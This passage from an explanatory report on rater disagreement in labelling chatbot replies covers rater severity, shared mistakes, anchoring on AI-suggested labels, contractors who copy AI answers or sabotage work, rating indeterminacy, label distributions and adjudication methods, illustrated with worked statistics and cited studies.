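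Some raters are strict because they hold chatbots to a higher standard, and an analyst who adjusts their scores treats that opinion as an error. This is a sound objection to adjusting some labels. The damage is limited, though, because severity adjustment moves all of a rater's scores together. It preserves a rater's preference for short replies over long ones, for example, and removes only their view of how good replies are in general.

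Whether to adjust for a rater's strictness or leniency depends on the rubric. OpenAI's accuracy rule for summaries allowed a score of at most 5 if the summary said anything that wasn't in the original text. A rater who gave such a summary a 7 had broken the rule, so correcting for that kind of leniency loses nothing useful. For overall quality, OpenAI told raters to include any other aspects they felt were important. A low score there may well be a considered opinion, and the raw scores are a better guide if the developer wants to know what share of people would be satisfied.

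Groups of raters can also differ on particular subjects. If nurses are stricter than other raters only about replies on medicines, a single severity for each person will obscure the difference. The analyst can add a term for each combination of group and subject, and report it. Sachdeva and Boudol added similar terms for their LLMs, one for each combination of model and group targeted by the comments. All nine models were more likely to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted. These terms show a difference, but someone still has to decide whether to remove it as bias or keep it as a view.

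The objection is much stronger against Dawid and Skene's model, which assumes that every item has one true label. Suppose that seven of ten raters find a joke acceptable and three find it offensive, and that the model has estimated everyone's accuracy at 70%. If both labels are equally common, the odds that the joke is acceptable are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The model therefore gives a 97% probability that the joke is acceptable, even though three of the ten raters found it offensive. For questions like this, the organisation should publish the seven-to-three split and use the model only to find raters who weren't paying attention.

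## Why agreement and correctness can come apart

Raters may agree because they all noticed the same fault in a reply. They may also agree because they share a false belief, follow the same bad rule or copy their answers from the same chatbot, and the agreement figure can be the same in each case. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because two raters can both have good reasons for giving different labels.

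### Mistakes that raters share

Voting removes mistakes only when raters make different ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people used web searches to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. The researchers treated existing labels from high-quality raters as correct. Individual ratings matched those labels 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received five or six ratings on average, and the most common rating matched the label 80.6% of the time.

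If five people are each right 75.1% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority should be right about 90% of the time. The mistakes in this study must have overlapped a good deal. Some sentences were probably hard for everyone to check, and people who search for the same claim may land on the same misleading page. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, since the researchers counted ties as "inaccurate" and treated "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

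Adding raters makes the majority vote less likely to be correct on an item that most people get wrong. If only 40% of raters would label an item correctly, a majority vote of five raters is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right 15% of the time.

Raters who talk before they label also make the same mistakes. Suppose two people are each right on 85% of yes/no items, but the second copies the first's answer on half the items. Their agreement rises from 74.5% to 87%, while their accuracy stays at 85%. An analyst who assumed their mistakes were independent would infer from the 87% agreement that each is right 93% of the time.

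A rubric can also lead careful, independent raters to the same wrong answer, for example by giving a point to any reply that advises the user to see a doctor. Kraus and Kroll argue that any exhaustive definition of a concept such as a good meeting summary will depart from how ordinary people understand it. They prefer to rely on that ordinary understanding and accept some disagreement.

Their advice is in tension with the evidence that specific rules raise agreement, as they seem to have done for harmful replies in English and Yoruba. A team can test whether its rules are too specific by asking people outside the project to judge a sample of replies without the rubric. If trained raters agree with one another 95% of the time but match the outsiders' majority judgment only 70% of the time, the rubric probably measures something other than what the outsiders care about.

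### Suggested labels

Labelling software sometimes shows raters a model's suggested label and asks them to accept or correct it. Suppose raters are right on 80% of yes/no items when they work alone, and the suggestions are right on 70%. Raters accept the suggestion without thinking on half the items and judge the other half themselves. If mistakes are otherwise independent, the results are as follows.

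| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 73% |
| One rater's accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the majority of three | 90% | 79% |
| Model's agreement with that majority | 66% | 87% |

The raters agree more although they are less accurate, and the model that made the suggestions looks much better than it is.

Researchers documented this effect before modern chatbots existed. Linguists often built answer keys by correcting the output of a parser, a program that marks the grammatical structure of a sentence. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues tested this practice on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one trained student corrected another student's draft annotation, and two more each corrected a draft from a different parser. None of them knew where the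 drafts came from.

The two parsers each got about 82% of words right when scored against the corrected human drafts. When the answer key was made from one parser's drafts, that parser scored 88% or 89% and the other scored 84% or 85%. A developer who built an answer key from either parser's drafts would have concluded that this parser was about four points better than an equally good competitor.

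The keys made from parser drafts were also worse. Where they differed from the human-based key, a fifth student who didn't know which was which preferred the human version 57% to 64% of the time. Most of the loss in quality came from errors that only one parser made. When both parsers had proposed the same thing and a reviewer had approved it, the student preferred the human version only 52% to 58% of the time.

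Good label suggestions can raise accuracy as well as agreement. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students label tweets according to whether the tweets supported government measures against the pandemic. On 60 tweets that experts had already labelled, students without suggestions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 and matched the experts 71% of the time. Students who saw suggestions from a fixed model had a kappa of 0.78 and matched the experts 91% of the time.

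Those 60 tweets came from the set of 200 that the researchers had used to train the model, so its suggestions matched the experts on 97% of them. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, a model of this type was right only 68% of the time. The study shows what happens when suggestions are nearly always right, but gives much weaker evidence about accuracy on new tweets. The students did reject more than a quarter of the suggestions overall.

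One student in a third group accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second per tweet, and the researchers removed that student's labels. The suggestions for that group matched the experts' labels on 94% of the 60 test tweets, so a student who accepted them all would have scored 94%, compared with 71% for students who worked unaided. Gold items can't reveal this behaviour unless some of them come with wrong suggestions.

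LLMs make it easy to suggest labels for almost any task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled quotes from community conversations rather than AI outputs. In the main part, five people marked which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 quotes about Covid in New York. Some worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, with or without a note that they came from an AI, or saw the suggested labels already highlighted.

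When raters couldn't see GPT-4's suggested labels, all five chose the same label as GPT-4 for 8% of its suggestions. When the suggested labels were already highlighted, all five agreed with GPT-4 on 38%. By the more usual standard of three raters out of five, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the software presented the suggestions.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the crowd's majority labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model applies labels wrongly or misses them. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters had seen its suggestions.

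The suggestions saved no time, although raters who saw them also had to answer an extra question about whether they were helpful. They also changed what an analyst would conclude about the community. Unaided raters found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in four quotes, while raters who saw text suggestions found it in 19. Raters failed 11.6% of the questions that tested basic understanding, and this rate did not differ significantly between the conditions, so those checks would not have revealed the suggestions' influence.

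Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers for the quotes, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-4's suggestions made the labels less accurate. GPT-4 may have spotted themes that tired crowdworkers missed. But labels suggested by a model are unfit for testing that model, however many people approved each one.

Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of AI help for raters checking Gemini's sentences. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the AI too much. Showing search results and selected quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The best arrangement used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and sent the other sentences to people who saw only the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

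As raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A team that tests an assistant on new raters should therefore test it again some weeks later.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives milder evidence of the same problem. People in the study worked on 122 items about which a model was unsure. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 items the model had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People gained more when the model was right, but they weren't measurably harmed when it was wrong, perhaps because its second answer was sometimes correct.

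A team that shows raters suggested labels can still measure agreement properly by hiding the suggestions on a random sample of shared items. It can also ask raters to record their own label before the suggestion appears, which preserves their independent answer even if they later change it.

### Raters who copy an AI or sabotage the work

Some raters use AI suggestions without permission. Cox reported in September 2026 that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI to do their work. One contractor said that people were caught "all the time". Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter.

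A fourth person, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random without looking at them or chose the worst output to sabotage the training. These anonymous accounts don't show how common these behaviours are, but each would affect agreement differently.

Suppose raters choose the better of two replies, with no ties, and the better reply is equally likely to appear first or second. Careful raters are right 85% of the time. A saboteur picks whichever reply seems worse, and so is right 15% of the time. An AI is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to people's.

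| Rater's behaviour | Agreement with a careful rater | Agreement with another rater who does the same | Accuracy of the majority with two careful raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 74.5% | 74.5% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Picks the worse reply | 25.5% | 74.5% | 76% |
| Copies the AI | 71% | 100% | 93% |

A random rater has a kappa of about zero with everyone. A consistent saboteur has a kappa of about −0.49 with careful raters, which is even easier to spot. Weighting votes by error rates can make the saboteur's labels useful. A rater who sabotages half the items and judges the rest carefully is harder to identify, because they agree with careful raters 50% of the time, the same as a rater who chooses at random.

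Copying the AI's label is the hardest habit to detect from agreement rates. A copier agrees with careful raters only 3.5 percentage points less often than careful raters agree with one another, and a team would need more than 600 shared items to distinguish the two rates reliably. One copier does little harm to a majority vote. But two copiers always agree with each other, so they would look like the most reliable people on the team, and they would always outvote a single careful rater. The final label would then always be the AI's, which is right 80% of the time.

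An AI can be more accurate than the people it replaces, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was, so copying its answers could improve the labels. But the organisation could have run the AI itself for much less money, and it has lost the independent human judgement it was paying for. If it later tests an LLM judge on those labels, the judge's score may be too high for the same reason GPT-4's was.

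Reviewers who check contractors' work for OpenAI look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, according to Cox. Their instructions forbid AI-detection programs as unreliable and tell them to judge the overall pattern. Wording and punctuation can be useful clues in written critiques, but not when a rater only chooses between two replies and writes nothing. Speed is a weak clue on its own, since the Setswana raters became much faster early in the project without agreeing less.

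Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that needs only the labels. The organisation first has an LLM label the items. Then, among items to which the LLM gave the same label, it calculates for each rater

score = agreement with others on the same item − agreement with others on different items

Suppose an LLM labels 100 replies safe, and two careful raters each flag 20 of them as unsafe, including 12 that both flag. The raters agree on 84 replies. When one rater's label for a reply is compared with the other's label for an unrelated reply, the labels match about 68% of the time. The score is the difference between these two rates, 0.84 − 0.68, or 0.16. Two raters who copy the LLM label everything safe, so their labels match 100% of the time in both comparisons and they score zero. Raters who answer at random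 also score about zero.

Raters score only for information they add to the LLM's labels. Even an honest rater would score zero if they agreed with the LLM on every item, so the method suits tasks where people still notice things the LLM misses. The method also can't expose a mistaken belief that people share and the LLM doesn't, because the shared belief would raise their scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two sets of subjective labels, using five LLMs and simulated cheats, and found it the most robust of the methods they compared on mixed groups of raters. It worked under the conditions they required when the organisation used the same LLM as the cheats. It also assumes that a person either does an item properly or copies the LLM's answer. Without gold items, it is much harder to catch someone who reads the reply, consults the LLM and then decides which answer to give.

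### When more than one label is reasonable

Careful raters can disagree because the rubric permits both of their answers. If a chatbot's reply gently mocks the user, one rater may call it toxic because mockery is hostile, while another calls it acceptable because the user had asked for a joke. Either rater might admit that the other label was reasonable, but the form usually makes them pick only one, which is known as a forced choice.

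In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could consider several labels correct. They suggest asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable, and call the marked labels a "response set". A rater who thinks the mocking reply could reasonably be labelled "toxic" or "acceptable" would mark both.

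Forced choices don't record whether a rater would also accept another label. Suppose that 30% of raters call a reply toxic and 70% call it acceptable. If none of the 70% would also accept "toxic", then 30% of all raters consider that label reasonable. If 30% of the 70% would accept it, the figure rises to 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 51%. A filter that blocks replies when at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label should let the reply through in the first case and block it in the second, even though the forced choices are the same in both.

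This can lead a developer to choose the wrong LLM judge. Suppose that 60 of 100 replies are clearly acceptable and 10 are clearly toxic. Raters consider either label reasonable for the other 30, but choose "acceptable" when they can give only one. Judge A marks those 30 only as "acceptable", even when allowed to mark both labels. Judge B marks both when allowed to, but picks "toxic" when it has to choose one.

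On forced choices, judge A matches the raters on all 100 replies and judge B on only 70. But if the developer wants to block every reply that people could reasonably call toxic, B makes the right decision on all 100 and A on only 70. A developer relying on the usual test would therefore choose A, which lets 30 such replies through.

Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing an LLM judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. The tasks included judging the fluency and factual consistency of text, though some used pairs of human-written sentences instead of AI outputs. The researchers measured how well each chosen judge would filter content or estimate how common a property was. Judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

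That 31% is the largest loss, not a typical one, and it rests partly on simulation. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who gave a negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this rate over the range they had measured in LLMs. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of human labels with the judge's, did nearly as well as the response sets until the rate reached about 20% to 30%. A team would have to measure whether the rate exceeds that level among people rating chatbot replies.

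In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating on just 100 items recovered most of the benefit. Writing instructions that settle the ambiguity is simpler still, and is the researchers' first recommendation. A rubric could include a "maybe" label and define when to use it, or tell raters to choose "toxic" whenever they consider it reasonable. Marking every reasonable label takes more thought from raters, so teams may want to keep it for items that a clearer rubric can't settle.

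### Keeping the spread of labels

An organisation can also record how many people chose each label instead of reducing their choices to a single label. This record, called a label distribution, shows the difference between a reply that everyone finds acceptable and one that four in ten people object to.

The spread of labels is informative only if another group of people would produce something similar. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* offers some evidence that they would, though it studied political texts rather than AI outputs. The researchers gave crowdworkers texts that had divided either LLMs or a separate group of human raters, along with texts that hadn't. They measured the spread of the crowdworkers' labels with Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random for a text will differ. It was 14 percentage points higher for the texts on which LLMs had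 agreed least than for those on which they had agreed most, and 10 points higher for texts that had divided the human raters than for texts on which those raters were unanimous.

The distribution of labels still includes careless ones. If one rater in ten clicks at random on a yes/no question, an item on which everyone else agrees will show about 5% dissent. Because some disagreement always comes from error, Kraus and Kroll criticise the view that every label on a subjective question is equally valid. Teams should therefore use items with clear answers to find and remove inattentive raters before interpreting the spread of labels on other items.

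Small groups of raters also measure opinion poorly. If 30% of people would object to a reply, none of five raters will object 17% of the time, and most of them will object 16% of the time. The standard error of the estimated share is about 20 percentage points with five raters and still about 10 with 20 raters.

An organisation can collect a distribution of labels first and decide how to act on it later. This answers the main objection to distributions, which is that someone eventually has to make a decision. A filter either blocks a reply or lets it through, and an organisation can't instruct a chatbot to be 70% willing to discuss a subject. But it could use the same distribution for a children's app that blocks anything 10% of people object to and a writing tool that blocks only what most people reject. If it had kept only majority labels, it would have to collect new ones for the children's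 app.

Training doesn't always need a single answer either. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that 70% when A's reward is higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training on a unanimous label would keep pushing the two rewards further apart. The benefit of keeping individual labels depends on the training method, since those labels alone didn't help the standard reward models described earlier.

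### Choosing how to settle disagreement

The best method depends mostly on whether the question has one right answer, and on whether the raters are likely to find it.

| Method | Conditions that favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One right answer, and raters who make different mistakes | A shared mistake wins the vote |
| Adjudication | Difficult or costly items that research or discussion can settle | Nobody reviews mistakes on which the first raters agreed |
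| Single expert | A narrow product with one person responsible for its standards | Hides that person's mistakes and other reasonable views |
| Label distribution | Questions of taste or values, with many raters per item | Needs more labels, and errors can look like opinions |

Voting is a good default for simple factual questions, while adjudication has to settle disputes well to justify its extra cost. If two raters are each right 85% of the time and make mistakes independently, they disagree on 25.5% of yes/no items. A third vote from someone equally accurate settles 85% of those disputes correctly and brings overall accuracy to 94%. A discussion that settles only 70% of disputes correctly, perhaps because the more confident person usually wins, brings overall accuracy to 90%. An adjudicator who looks up the answer and settles 95% of them correctly brings it to 96%.

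Neither method addresses the 2.25% of items that both raters get wrong, and that share is larger if the raters tend to make mistakes on the same items. The adjudicator should therefore review a random sample of agreed items as well as the disputed ones.

*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends that small and medium-sized companies make one domain expert a "benevolent dictator" over quality, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. This avoids long arguments and produces a consistent standard. The page also suggests that if a company feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction, its product may be too broad, but says organisations working across several subjects or cultures may need more than one rater.

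This is sensible advice for a team that needs to make decisions quickly and can accept one person's view. It is riskier where a wrong label could hurt someone, because a single expert produces no disagreements to investigate. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and a company that had hired only one of them would not have seen those disagreements. Having a second expert label 100 random items without seeing the first expert's answers would reveal most of the problem at little cost.

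An organisation can use different methods for different questions. For a reply about medication, a pharmacist can decide whether the dose is right, while ratings from 20 ordinary users show how many of them find the tone patronising.
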